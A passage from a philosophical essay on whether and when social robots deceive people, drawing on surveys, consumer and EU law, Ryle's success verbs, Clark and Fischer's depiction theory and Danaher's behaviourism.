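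They borrow a comparison with puppets, whose audience responds to the character while knowing that somebody else controls it. But in a Wizard of Oz study, the researchers keep the operator secret and intend participants to believe that the robot is working on its own, which the researchers know to be false. If the participants believe it, the researchers have deceived them on the traditional definition. The robot does not intend to deceive anyone, although its operator may.

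The participant's other beliefs may be closer to the truth than they would be if the robot had no human operator. If she thinks the robot understands her, she is right that she is talking to something that understands, but, like Roxane, she is wrong about who it is. If the operator is glad to meet her and has the robot say so, the gladness it expresses is real.

Hidden control also has features of two of Danaher's categories. The robot seems to have a conversational skill that it lacks, which is superficial state deception, and it conceals that somebody is listening, which resembles hidden state deception. Sætra thinks the two always go together, because a robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy. That example is not quite convincing, since Danaher's hidden states are ones that the robot has. Sætra's better example is a robot that holds its chin as though pondering a question,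 which hides its ability to answer at once.

When a robot is demonstrated outside the laboratory, the explanation of how it is controlled may not reach everyone who sees it. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots called Optimus served drinks and chatted with guests while people helped to control them remotely. In a video from the event, one robot tells a guest that a human is assisting it. A guest who heard this knew about the human help, but someone who saw only a clip of a robot pouring a drink could easily have thought that it was acting alone. Whether the company deceived that viewer, in the traditional sense, depends on what it wanted viewers to think. Telling people who ask is some evidence against an intention to deceive, though a company could also count on few people asking.

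The disclosure has to be about the right fact. Babel and colleagues propose a scale of four levels of humanlike deception, from machines that make no claim to be like us to machines that claim emotions or a lasting self. At the second-lowest level, which they think should be standard for most applications, a humanlike system is open about its nature and reminds people that it is "just a robot". But if an operator is speaking through the robot, this reminder misleads the user, who may tell a machine things that she would not tell a stranger.

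### Whom people identify as deceptive

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked people about three stories based on Danaher's categories. They analysed answers from 498 people recruited online, each of whom read one story:

- A robot that helps to care for Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, tells her that her husband will be home soon. It knows that he died about three years ago.
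- A housekeeping robot in a holiday rental records video while it works, without the guest, Alex, knowing.
- A robot working in a home goods shop helps a colleague, Anita, carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow, although it cannot feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and finds someone else to help.

Participants said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100, and rated their approval from −100 to 100. They also explained whether they thought anyone else had behaved deceptively.

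| Story | Called the behaviour deceptive | Average deceptiveness | Average approval | Named nobody besides the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | 55% | 62.4 | 22.7 | 79% |
| Secret recording | 73% | 78.3 | −74.6 | 20% |
| Complaint of soreness | 55% | 60.4 | −39.3 | 75% |

People evidently separated deception from wrongdoing, since they found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the complaint but approved of the lie far more. The researchers had expected more uncertainty about the complaint, because philosophers disagree about such cases, but a similar share of people, 20% to 23%, were unsure about each of the three stories.

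In the story about the recording, 111 of the 161 participants named the property's owner or manager as deceptive, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. This does not fit the abstract, where Rosero and colleagues say that people attribute the deception more to the designers than to the robot. In a news summary, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, Brewer Gillham (2024) likewise reports that people usually blame third parties such as developers for unacceptable deceptions. Rosero and colleagues asked participants who else was deceptive, not who was to blame, and in two of the stories most participants named nobody else.

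The answers suggest that people look for a person with an obvious use for the deception. Participants were not told who arranged the recording, but a landlord might well want a video of his guests. Those who read about the robot's complaint of soreness were told that researchers had put it in the shop to study relationships between workers, and that its topics of conversation gave it the best chance of forming strong bonds. Surprisingly, most of them still did not trace the complaint to anyone's plan. Only one person named the researchers as deceptive, while 21 named the programmer or creator.

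This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that people see robots simply as their makers' tools. The question about "anyone else" may have encouraged participants to assume the robot was a deceiver. When participants had to justify the robot's behaviour, 46 of the 166 who read about the complaint mentioned its programming or said that a robot cannot deceive. Only 25 did so for the recording and 14 for the lie.

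### Legal tests without an intention to deceive

Consumer law requires less than the traditional definition of deception. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The Commission does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. If a product is aimed at a particular group, such as older people, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

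This drops both disputed conditions. The company could be liable if its advertisements would lead reasonable buyers to think the robot dog missed them, and if this belief was likely to affect their decision to buy it. The company could be liable even if it had not foreseen the misunderstanding and no buyer had yet made the mistake.

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive systems. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

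Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" might seem to require intent. The law firm Freshfields, in its summary of the European Commission's guidelines, applies "purposefully" to manipulative techniques. It treats deceptive techniques separately, as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Commission first published these guidelines in February 2025, and the version listed as European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is dated 29 July.

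*Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, still limits what a company has to answer for. It makes an exception to any assumption of intent if the distortion comes from outside factors the company could not control, including ones it could not reasonably foresee. So the Act treats unforeseen effects differently from foreseen ones, whereas the traditional definition separates foreseen effects from intended ones.

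Article 5 drops the success condition less clearly than the American standard does. The harm need only be likely, but the wording refers to causing people to take a decision, which suggests that the technique has to work on someone. Article 5 also requires more than a false belief. A patient who thinks that Paro loves her but does nothing differently as a result has not made a distorted decision or come to significant harm. The robot dog would be a better candidate for the prohibition if its whimpering led lonely owners to spend money they could not afford, since *Recital 29* counts serious damage to people's financial interests among the harms.

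Neither test shows that the traditional definition of deception is wrong. Legislators have practical reasons to leave out intention, which is hard to prove against a company with hundreds of employees, and to act before anyone has been harmed. The tests also apply to companies and people who sell or use the product, so a court could find that a robot's maker acted deceptively without deciding whether the robot deceived anyone.

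## Deceiving as a success verb

A company can break American consumer law with a robot that has not yet misled anybody. Philosophers who accept the success condition would say that this company has not deceived its customers, even if it tried to. They argue largely from the claim that "deceive" is a success verb, one that applies only when somebody is actually misled.

### Trying and achieving

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, distinguishes task verbs, which describe an activity, from achievement verbs, which also describe its outcome. "Treat" is a task verb and "cure" is the corresponding achievement verb, as with "hunt" and "find" or "travel" and "arrive". A doctor who cures a patient has usually treated him, but the patient also has to get well. Ryle's list of achievement verbs includes "deceive" alongside "win", "solve" and "persuade". If he is right, "the robot deceived her" describes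 an effect on her as well as what the robot did.

"Lie" behaves differently, as a few tests show:

- "She lied to him but he was not taken in" makes sense. "She deceived him but he was not taken in" sounds like a contradiction, as "She won the race but came third" does.
- People can lie in vain, just as they can aim at a target in vain. But nobody hits a target in vain, and it is odd to say that someone deceived a person in vain.
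- "She tried to deceive him" is a natural way to describe a lie that failed. "She tried to lie to him" suggests that she couldn't get the words out.
- If we learn that he never believed her, we take back "she deceived him" but not "she lied to him". Ryle would similarly withdraw a claim to have convinced a voter who turned out to have voted for the other side.

Another of Ryle's tests gives a less clear result. He thinks adverbs of effort go with tasks and not with achievements, so a doctor can treat a patient assiduously but cannot cure him assiduously. Yet "he carefully deceived her" sounds fine. One explanation is that we also use "deceive" for the scheme that leads to the false belief. Ryle notes that people often borrow achievement verbs for tasks that look likely to succeed, as when they say a runner is winning from the start. Similarly, a journalist might write that a company "is deceiving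 the public" with a new robot before knowing what the public believes.

Classifying "deceive" as a success verb does not show that deceiving requires intention. Ryle points out that an achievement can always be due to luck, and that a random jolt may repair a clock. His classification therefore supports the success condition, but the intention condition needs a separate argument.

There is some evidence that ordinary usage is looser than Ryle's. In experiments by Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2025), reported in *Self-Deception*, people treated a change of belief as sufficient but not necessary for self-deception. This finding may not apply to robots, because in self-deception the deceiver and the deceived are the same person.

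### What has to change in the user's mind

The simplest result of deception is a new false belief. When the ice cream robot that Kim and colleagues built holds out its cone, a customer may believe she is about to get it and close her hand just as the robot swings the cone away. Her false belief lasts less than a second, but the traditional definition sets no minimum duration. If she has seen the trick before and expects it, the robot can perform the same routine without deceiving her.

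Showing that a robot caused a false belief to persist is harder than showing that it caused a new one. Suppose a man thinks that his robot understands Portuguese, and keeps thinking so because it nods whenever he pauses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for this to count as deception, Chisholm and Feehan require that he would have given up the belief without the nodding, while a weaker version requires only that he would have been more likely to give it up. Either way, we need to know what he would have thought if the robot had not nodded.

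Chisholm and Feehan also recognise negative deception, in which the deceiver prevents someone from learning something true, or makes them lose a true belief, without giving them a false one. A robot with a camera hidden in its back might prevent its owner from learning that it records her. A robot that started dancing whenever its owner got up to switch off its microphone might make her forget that the microphone was on.

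Critics reply that keeping people ignorant is not deceiving them. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is doesn't have a false belief about it, as someone who thinks it is Riga does. Artiga and Paternotte, however, allow that a victim of human deception may only fail to acquire a true belief. The critics seem right about the owner who forgets about the microphone, but the case of the hidden camera is less clear. Even if the owner has never thought about cameras, she probably assumes that she is alone in her kitchen, which is false in the relevant sense.

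A looser definition also counts omissions as deception. On this view, a parent who lets a child go on believing in Santa Claus deceives the child. A robot might likewise deceive a girl who told it "You missed me!" if it had a suitable correction in its repertoire but did not use it. Chisholm and Feehan think that deception can be unintentional. If we also drop the requirement of intent, a robot with a calendar would deceive its owner whenever it let her forget a dentist's appointment, which is hard to accept.

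Some accounts of deception require only a shift in confidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her robot recognises her face, when in fact it cannot recognise anyone. It turns towards her as she comes in, and she raises her estimate to 40%. On the measure that Skyrms applies to animal signals, the robot has given her log₂(0.4/0.2) = 1 bit of misinformation. She still thinks the robot probably does not recognise her, so she lacks the false belief that the traditional definition requires.

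Counting every such shift would make deception very common, because a rise from 20% to 21% would be enough. Skyrms's measure can also miss a robot's role in maintaining a false belief. Suppose the man with the nodding robot is 80% sure that it understands him and 95% sure that it will nod at his next pause, and that his confidence that it understands him would fall to 20% if it didn't nod. That confidence must then be about 83% after a nod, since 0.95 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.80. The nod therefore carries only about 0.06 bits of misinformation, although it may be all that keeps him from realising his mistake.

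### Definitions without a fooled user

Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act to make someone believe something known to be untrue, and credit the definition to a 1981 chapter by the psychologists Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal. On this definition, an attempt counts as deception even if it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes another psychologist, Vrij, whose definition of lying explicitly covers any "successful or unsuccessful deliberate attempt" to create such a belief without forewarning. This usage suits researchers who study how deceivers talk and move, because a liar's voice may shake whether or not anyone believes him.

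The number of deceptions in an experiment can depend on the definition used. Wagner and Arkin's wheeled robot hid successfully in 15 of 20 trials. If it had the required aim, it deceived in all 20 by Zuckerman's standard, but in at most 15 if deceiving requires success. Anyone who defines deception by its aim has to reject the success argument, but can still accept the intention argument.

Danaher's definition, in which a signal breaks expectations for an ulterior end, does not require a fooled user either. However, he first describes robotic deception, in what he calls a rough first pass, as a signal that creates a false or misleading impression among the people who interact with the robot, which seems to require that someone is misled. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) adopt this wording as their definition in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, so they have to look for people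 who have formed the impression.

Pezzica (2022), in *On Talkwithability. Communicative Affordances and Robotic Deception*, argues that a robot is deceptive when its design suggests it can do something that it can't. The argument uses the idea of an affordance, a use that an object offers to a particular person. A door, for instance, affords opening. Some affordances are only apparent, as when the cartoon character Wile E. Coyote runs into a tunnel painted on a wall. We can talk to a toaster, but nothing about it suggests that it will talk back. A robot with a face and lifelike movements may suggest that we can have a humanlike conversation with it, a property that Pezzica calls "talkwithability". If we can't, Pezzica counts the robot as deceptive because of its design rather than anything it does.

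In 2022, Pezzica thought robots were far from being able to converse like people. Language models have since narrowed that gap, but the same test applies to other abilities, as when a robot's glass eyes suggest that it can see.

Babel and colleagues grade robots by what they claim about themselves, in words or through their appearance and behaviour. A robot may claim humanlikeness, agency (acting by itself towards a goal) or selfhood (a lasting identity with feelings of its own). Each claim presupposes the ones before it, which gives four levels:

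- **Level 0:** The robot makes none of these claims. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner is an example.
- **Level 1:** The robot is humanlike but open about being a machine, such as a service robot that reminds people it is just a robot.
- **Level 2:** The robot also claims agency, for example by saying "I", and does not correct users who read more into this. An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" belongs here.
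- **Level 3:** The robot claims selfhood, for example by telling a patient that it will be upset if she doesn't take her medication.

A single sentence can change a robot's level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, then to Level 1 if it adds that it was joking and cannot love anything. Babel and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. They lean towards Level 1 for the version in which NAO cited its computer vision system. They place the more influential version, in which NAO said that using its guess would make it happy, close to Level 3.

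The levels describe a robot's claims, not their effects. A vacuum cleaner remains at Level 0 even if its owner names it and becomes convinced that it is fond of her. A robot that professes its love is at Level 3 even if nobody believes it. Babel and colleagues call Level 1 a form of deception too. Someone who accepts the success condition would disagree unless the robot's appearance fooled people despite its reminders.

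### Deceptive designs and deceived users

Wang and colleagues sort earlier definitions into those based on a robot's design and those based on its user, and they find work by Sharkey and Sharkey in both groups. This suggests that we could settle the dispute by calling a design deceptive if it tends to give people false beliefs, and a user deceived if she ends up with one.

Ryle's discussion of dispositions helps to explain why we might want both terms. Sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in water, even if it never leaves the bowl. "Deceptive" seems to work in the same way, so a robot could be deceptive while still in its box. But someone who says "The robot deceived her" is reporting an event. Even if present-day robots seldom deceive, as the success argument concludes, their designs may often be deceptive. Someone who accepts the argument could therefore agree with much of what Pezzica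 says.

But whether a design is deceptive in this sense depends on its users. If a robot had spent years in thousands of homes without fooling anyone, we would have good reason to doubt that its design was deceptive. Pezzica describes a perceived affordance as a relation between the robot and the person, and proposes either changing the robot or educating people about it. If education worked, the robot would stop being deceptive without any change to its design.

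It is also hard to find out which designs tend to deceive users. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia using social robots and found too little evidence to say which features lead to deception. Listing a robot's humanlike features or rating it on Babel and colleagues' scale does not supply that evidence.

The distinction also does not help with the intention condition. A robot's design could be deceptive and its user deceived even if nobody meant her to believe anything false, and people would still disagree about whether the robot had deceived her.

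### One robot and ten visitors

Suppose a company shows a humanoid robot to ten visitors, one at a time. The robot smiles, plays a few recorded sentences and tells each visitor, "I'm so happy to talk to you." It feels nothing and cannot hold a conversation, but the company wants the visitors to believe that the robot is happy to talk to them.

Suppose a robot greets ten visitors by saying that it is happy, and this fools two of them. One arrives with no opinion and leaves believing that the robot was happy. The other already believed an advertisement that said the robot enjoys company, but would have stopped believing it if the robot had said nothing. Three more visitors still do not believe that the robot is happy, but raise their estimate of the chance from 5% to 20%. The remaining five think the greeting is a recording and do not change their minds. Suppose too that we know what all ten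 really believe, even if some are only playing along.

| What counts as deception | What the definition reports |
|---|---|
| Intentionally causing a new false belief | The company deceived one visitor |
| Intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief | The company deceived two visitors and failed to deceive eight |
| Causing or sustaining a false belief, intentionally or not | The robot deceived two visitors |
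| Any shift in confidence towards something false | The robot misinformed at least four visitors |
| Aiming to cause a false belief | The company's conduct towards all ten visitors was deception |
| Using a signal that breaks expectations for an ulterior end | The greeting was deceptive all ten times |
| Signalling an ability that the robot lacks | The robot has a deceptive design |
| Claiming feelings or a lasting self | The robot is at Level 3 |

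The count of shifts in confidence could be five if the greeting also made the visitor who had read the advertisement more confident. Danaher himself might not call the greeting deceptive, because he regards a robot that shows only a few signs of a feeling as unsophisticated. The table applies his three conditions on the assumption that people expect such a greeting only from a happy speaker.

The rows are compatible descriptions of what happened. If all ten visitors had taken the greeting for a recording, there would be no deception under the definitions that require a result, and the findings under the others would not change. Someone who wants to judge the company may care most about what it attempted, but we can't learn from the attempt how many people believe that robots have feelings.

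The example also shows that "robots can deceive" is ambiguous. According to Ryle, saying that someone can solve anagrams means that they can be relied on to succeed reasonably often, even without luck. But "stones can float" is true just because pumice does. One fooled visitor is enough to show that the robot can deceive people in this second sense. Fooling two visitors out of ten is weak evidence that it can do so reliably, but this depends on who the two were. If they were the only small children in the group, the robot may be able to fool small children nearly every time, even though its overall rate is only 20%.

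## What counts as being fooled by a robot

In the example of the ten visitors, we knew what each of them believed about the robot's greeting. Researchers have to infer such beliefs from what people say and do. A visitor who tells the robot "I'm happy to meet you too" may think the robot is happy, but she may also be joking or just polite. If she does think it is happy, the robot has fooled her only if she is wrong. Researchers disagree about when users really have such beliefs and about whether the beliefs are false.

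### Beliefs and other responses

Suppose Ruth owns a robot dog and tells a researcher that it has feelings. When it lies in the corner, she says it is sulking. She winces when a visitor kicks it, and she puts out a bowl of water for it when she plays with her grandson. She might do any of these things because she believes the dog feels something, but each could have another explanation.

The bowl of water may be make-believe, with Ruth knowingly treating the dog as if it were alive. Her remark about sulking attributes a mental state to the dog, but people often attribute mental states to things they know have none. A driver may beg a car to start without thinking it can hear. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, argues that this habit comes from interacting with things as we would with a person, whatever we believe about them.

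Emotional reactions are not much better as evidence. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2022) describes an experiment in which adults watched a video of someone either stroking and feeding Pleo, a small robot dinosaur, or choking it and banging its head on a table. Those who saw the violent video were more physically aroused and said they felt more pity for Pleo. But films have similar effects. When 150 students watched a graveside scene from *Steel Magnolias*, about a fifth cried, and presumably none thought the actress had lost her daughter.

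Ruth's statement to the researcher is the best evidence of the four, though its strength depends on how she understood the question. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, discussed by Clark and Fischer, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said Robovie had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that "Robovie" can refer either to the machine or to the character it plays. If so, some of the children may have meant that Robovie has feelings in the sense that Hamlet does.

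A question's wording can also lead people to answer metaphorically. In another study, people rated how far each of several gadgets, such as Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner, had "a mind of its own". Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, say that people would have answered no if asked whether the gadgets literally had minds. They are probably right about the alarm clock, but people might answer differently about a robot that tells them it missed them.

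### Stage magic

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares robots to stage magic in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (2017). He starts from an essay by Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who thought computer interface designers could learn from magicians. Tognazzini says a magic show consists of two acts at once, the one the magician performs and the one the spectators perceive. He considers the show honest as long as the magician does not claim to be supernatural outside the theatre. By the same standard, a company could honestly give a robot an affectionate character if users knew the affection was an act.

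Coeckelbergh thinks this comparison makes the user too passive. A robot companion needs someone to play along with it, so he describes the designer, the robot and the user as performing together. If the performance succeeds, the user experiences the robot as having emotions, not merely appearing to have them. It fails if other people, or the user later, say the emotions are not real. He thinks we could describe all this, and criticise it where necessary, without using the word "deception".

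His account explains why the same robot can delight one person and leave another unmoved. But a performance can succeed with a user who is playing along as well as with one who is convinced, and we have to tell them apart to apply the success condition. We may not need the word "deception", but we would still want to know which user has a false belief.

### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer argue that people can chat with a robot while knowing it is a machine because they treat social robots as depictions of social agents, much like puppets or ventriloquists' dummies. We can think of Michelangelo's *David* as a block of marble, as a statue, or as a young man about to fight Goliath. Similarly, we can think of a robot as machinery, as a depiction, or as the character it depicts. People engage with the character while remaining aware, at least in the background, that the robot is a depiction.

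In one of Clark and Fischer's examples, a robot called Smooth says "Cheers!" to a group of Danes. A woman lifts her glass and answers "Cheers", although the robot has no arms and could not drink with her. She then speaks to a friend in Danish, which the robot has not used. This would have been rude in front of a person. Her two friends never join in. Clark and Fischer also report that 97% of participants returned Robovie's greeting, but only 40% returned the greeting of a robotic wheelchair in another study. They take such differences to show that people can choose whether to play along.

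If people usually think about robots this way, few people have false beliefs about a robot's feelings, just as few people at a performance of *Hamlet* think they have witnessed a killing. But several published replies to Clark and Fischer dispute the account. Eng, Chi and Gray argue that people see robots as real social agents, especially when they interact with them. Clark and Fischer answer that saying people see something "as" a real agent implies that it is not one, so Eng and colleagues must agree that robots are depictions.

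That answer is about what robots are, but the objection was about what people think. A tourist who asks a waxwork policeman for directions thinks it is a real policeman. The waxwork is a depiction, but he does not know that, so he has made a mistake.

In another reply, Friedman and Tasimi raise the possibility that people see robots as genuine agents with limited minds. This is hard to rule out, because someone who thinks her robot dog has faint feelings might play with it, laugh at it and switch it off at night, just as someone who was pretending would. Clark and Fischer point out that Aibo owners in an online forum called it a pal or one of the family, but 75% of the postings also contained words like "battery", "computer" or "toy". This shows that the owners knew Aibo was an artefact, but they could still have thought it had feelings, since a person can believe that something runs on a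 battery and also that it gets lonely.

The account therefore explains well how a person can enjoy a robot's company without being wrong about it, but we can't assume that any particular user is doing this. Clark and Fischer leave open what children of different ages understand about social robots.

### Responses that need no belief

Some of the replies also object that our responses to robots are often too fast to involve pretending. Reeves compares them to the way our stomachs lurch when the camera flies over a mountain ridge in an IMAX film. Clark and Fischer accept that such responses occur and say they help us become absorbed in depictions.

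In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (2018), Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel treat emotions as a way for two or more parties to coordinate their behaviour. When a robot smiles, the smile can trigger an immediate emotional reaction without the user first working out what the robot feels. They conclude, in a passage Danaher quotes, that humanlike design "does not require any false beliefs".

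Psychology offers some support for this. The review *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* (2016) reports that people's basic responses to seeing someone move are much the same whether they watch a human or an artificial agent, but that more complex social thinking depends on which of the two they believe they are watching. Someone could therefore respond to a robot's gestures as she would to a person's without mistaking the robot for a person.

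But Damiano and Dumouchel conclude only that people don't need false beliefs to respond to robots socially. A user may smile back at a robot automatically, without any false belief, and then wrongly conclude from the pleasant feeling this gives her that the robot likes her. Their argument is a reason not to count smiles as evidence that people have been fooled, but it doesn't show how many people have been.

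### Impressions that go uncorrected

Wang and colleagues try to say when a quick response of this kind becomes deception. They use dual-process theory from psychology, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 is fast and unconscious, and relies on familiar patterns. Type 2 is slower and can check or revise a first impression. When a robot cat purrs, Type 1 processing may give someone the impression that it is contented. She corrects that impression if she then reflects that the cat is a machine. They argue that false beliefs can arise without this correction.

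They distinguish this from a "willing suspension of disbelief", in which people set aside what they know to enjoy the robot. One person with dementia said of a robot cat, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" The speaker expressed sympathy but also said the cat wasn't real, so the remark is not evidence that the robot had fooled them. By contrast, a person with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its nappy. This looks more like an uncorrected impression that the baby was real, though an observer cannot be certain.

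The account is helpful because it explains how the same behaviour can deceive one person but not another, or the same person at some times but not others. Wang and colleagues think the balance between the two types of thinking may fluctuate in people with dementia. However, they offer it as an interpretation of other researchers' studies, which did not set out to measure the two types of thinking, and it has two weaknesses.

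An impression may persist after the person has rejected it. People hear a ventriloquist's voice coming from the dummy's mouth even if they know where it comes from. Clark and Fischer say the same thing happens with the robot Smooth, whose loudspeakers are in its ears. This suggests we should look for a belief, rather than an impression, when deciding whether someone has been fooled. Someone who has never thought about whether her robot cat is contented may have the impression that it is without having formed any belief, and we might have to ask her whether she believes it.

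Reflection can also cause a false belief. Suppose a man at first thinks his robot is just a gadget, but after months of conversation he reasons that nothing could talk so perceptively about loneliness without having felt it. If he is wrong, slow, deliberate thinking led him away from an accurate first impression.

### Whether knowledge protects people

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that robots trigger social instincts that people may be unable to resist, even when they are well informed about the robot. In the studies they cite, one robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that suited their cultural background. Another persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets".

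In another experiment, participants did menial tasks after hearing that they could stop whenever they liked. Each time they tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and nearly half obeyed. Berzuk and colleagues cite this as an example of work that is often staged to exaggerate the effect, but they still regard it as a warning.

The experiment shows that a robot can influence people, but it is weak evidence that the robot fooled them. Some participants explained that they had obeyed because they thought the robot could not respond to anything unexpected. They thought it was pointless to argue with an inflexible machine, not that the robot had a mind and would be disappointed in them.

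Berzuk and colleagues also mention parasocial relationships, the one-sided attachments that people form to film and television characters. A viewer can grieve for a character she knows never existed, and an owner may become attached to a robot she knows feels nothing. She might then spend too much money on it. That could be a good reason to regulate the robot, but under the success condition it has not deceived her about its feelings.

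Knowing what a robot is protects people somewhat against false beliefs, but less against influence. Berzuk and colleagues call social robots "fundamentally deceptive" partly because people respond to them so strongly, which conflates influence with false belief.

### Three claims behind the charge of deception

So far, we have assumed that a user who believes in a robot's feelings is wrong. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh questions this assumption. He divides the objection that emotional robots are deceptive into three claims:

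1. The robots intend to deceive people with their emotions.
2. Their emotions are not real.
3. They pretend to be a kind of entity that they are not.

He rejects the first claim because he thinks intention requires consciousness, which present-day robots do not have. He does think people have to assume good intentions to communicate emotionally with anything. An owner who suspected her cat of faking would never be sure what its purring meant. But for this purpose, it is enough that the robot does not appear to have bad intentions.

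The third claim is about what kind of thing the robot is, and beliefs about this are the easiest to assess. Anyone who thinks Paro is a living seal is wrong. Only the second claim is relevant to users who know Paro is a machine but think it is fond of them.

Coeckelbergh suggests that when people call a robot's emotions unreal, they mean that the emotions are inauthentic, either because they do not come from a living body or because they do not express an inner self. He accepts that these emotions are artificial, but asks why this should matter if people enjoy them, given that we respond emotionally to artificial characters in films and games. He also notes that some Eastern traditions deny that even human beings have an inner self.

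The comparison with films applies to people who are pretending, but not to someone who believes that her robot is fond of her. Whether she is being fooled depends on whether she is right, not on whether she is enjoying herself. The word "artificial" doesn't settle whether she is right, because it can describe a real thing, such as artificial light, or an imitation, such as an artificial tree. We would have to know what an emotion is to tell which of these an artificial emotion resembles.

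### Danaher's argument from behaviour

Danaher's ethical behaviourism lets us proceed without answering that question, because it treats behaviour as our best evidence about inner states that we cannot observe. To conclude that a robot's caring behaviour justifies believing that it cares, Danaher also needs the premise that what something is made of, or whether it has a brain, does not outweigh consistent and complete behavioural evidence.

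This premise is the most disputable part of the argument. Danaher supports it by pointing to people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else, and whose feelings we do not doubt are genuine. He thinks we would also find it hard to dismiss the feelings of someone who behaved normally but turned out to have no brain tissue at all. He adds that when we are unsure whom we owe duties to, we should include too many rather than too few.

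One can doubt this premise without thinking that only living tissue can feel. Learning why something behaves as it does can change what its behaviour is evidence of. If Ruth finds out that her robot dog's whimper is a recording that plays when its battery is low, she has lost a reason to think that the dog is sad. Danaher could reply that the dog's behaviour would soon reveal the difference, because it wouldn't whimper on other sad occasions. But a more sophisticated robot might say "I missed you" on all the right occasions because it runs on a language model trained on what people write to each other. Its words would then be weaker evidence of feeling than a person's.

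Danaher's point about duties does not fill this gap. A walker may treat an unfamiliar mushroom as poisonous without believing that it is. Similarly, the possibility that a robot has feelings might be a reason not to kick it without being much of a reason to believe it has them.

Even if the argument is sound, it has limited application to present-day robots. Paro coos and moves its flippers but does little else that an affectionate companion does, so a patient who believes that Paro loves her as her daughter does has gone beyond the evidence by Danaher's standard. The argument is more relevant to a robot that can talk about its affection and act on it over several years. Its user might be warranted in believing that it loves her, though that belief could still be false.

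Damiano and Dumouchel go further than Danaher. According to him, they hold that whether an emotional signal is true depends on how well it helps the parties coordinate, not on whether it matches an inner state. Paro's coo would be true in this sense if it led a patient to stroke the robot and the two kept interacting. Danaher thinks that claims about a robot's mental states can be more or less correct. His position is more plausible here, because useful signals can be false. A nurse who says "this won't hurt" may help a child keep still even if the injection does hurt.

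### Turkle, and Sharkey and Sharkey

Turkle holds that a relationship with a robot lacks the mutual feeling it seems to have. She accepts that simulated thinking might be a kind of thinking, but denies that simulated feeling is ever feeling. Coeckelbergh quotes her as saying that machines give us "performances of love". Sharkey and Sharkey go further than Turkle. According to Wang and colleagues, they hold that robots have neither thoughts nor subjective experiences.

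Damiano and Dumouchel think that critics like Turkle rely on an outdated dualism, which separates the mind from the behaviour that expresses it. But Turkle does not need dualism to say that a feeling is more than its expression. A migraine is not the same as groaning and lying down in a dark room, even though it is presumably a physical process in the brain.

A better objection is that Turkle's claim is too general. "Never" covers every robot that anyone could build, and we don't know enough about what feelings require to be sure the claim is true of all of them. However, the success condition only requires it to be true of the robots that people actually use. There is a strong case that it is true of Paro. Sensors, motors and fairly simple software can account for what Paro does, and nothing in that explanation gives us reason to think that Paro feels anything. There is more room for doubt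 about a robot that runs on an advanced language model. Someone who is certain that such a robot loves her is overconfident, but I would be just as overconfident if I claimed to have proved her wrong.

### Feeling, agency and life

Users can be right about one aspect of a robot and wrong about another. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is stuck under a sofa and keeps reversing. Its owner may think it is trying to get out, that it is frustrated, and that it will die if she doesn't rescue it. Her first belief is true on an undemanding account of goals. The second is probably false, and the third is certainly false because the vacuum cleaner is not alive.

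These properties do not have to occur together. A plant is alive but presumably feels nothing. The guarding robot in the hiding game has a goal, so a child may be right that it wants the box to stay shut, even if she is wrong that it would be upset if she opened the lid. Turkle could agree with this child about the robot's goal, but Sharkey and Sharkey might not.

People also separate these properties when they answer questions. Only 14% of Kahn's participants called Robovie a living being, and 38% would not say either way. Since 60% said it had feelings, at least 46% must have said so without calling it alive. In a survey by Gray and colleagues, people rated a robot low on experiences such as pain and fear, but moderate on agency, which included memory and self-control.

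It can be particularly hard to tell whether someone is wrong about agency. Clark and Fischer define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with people, so no robot qualifies. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) bases its definition on behaviour that users can see, and leaves out goals and intentions because a typical user could not know about them. A user who calls her robot a social agent is wrong by the first definition but may be right by the second, so researchers need to find out what she means before counting her as mistaken.

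### What a study must measure

To show that a robot has fooled someone, researchers need to find out:

- What she literally believes about the machine, as opposed to the character it plays, with separate questions about feeling, agency and life.
- Whether she acts on the belief when pretending would cost her something, for example by cancelling a holiday so that the robot will not be lonely.
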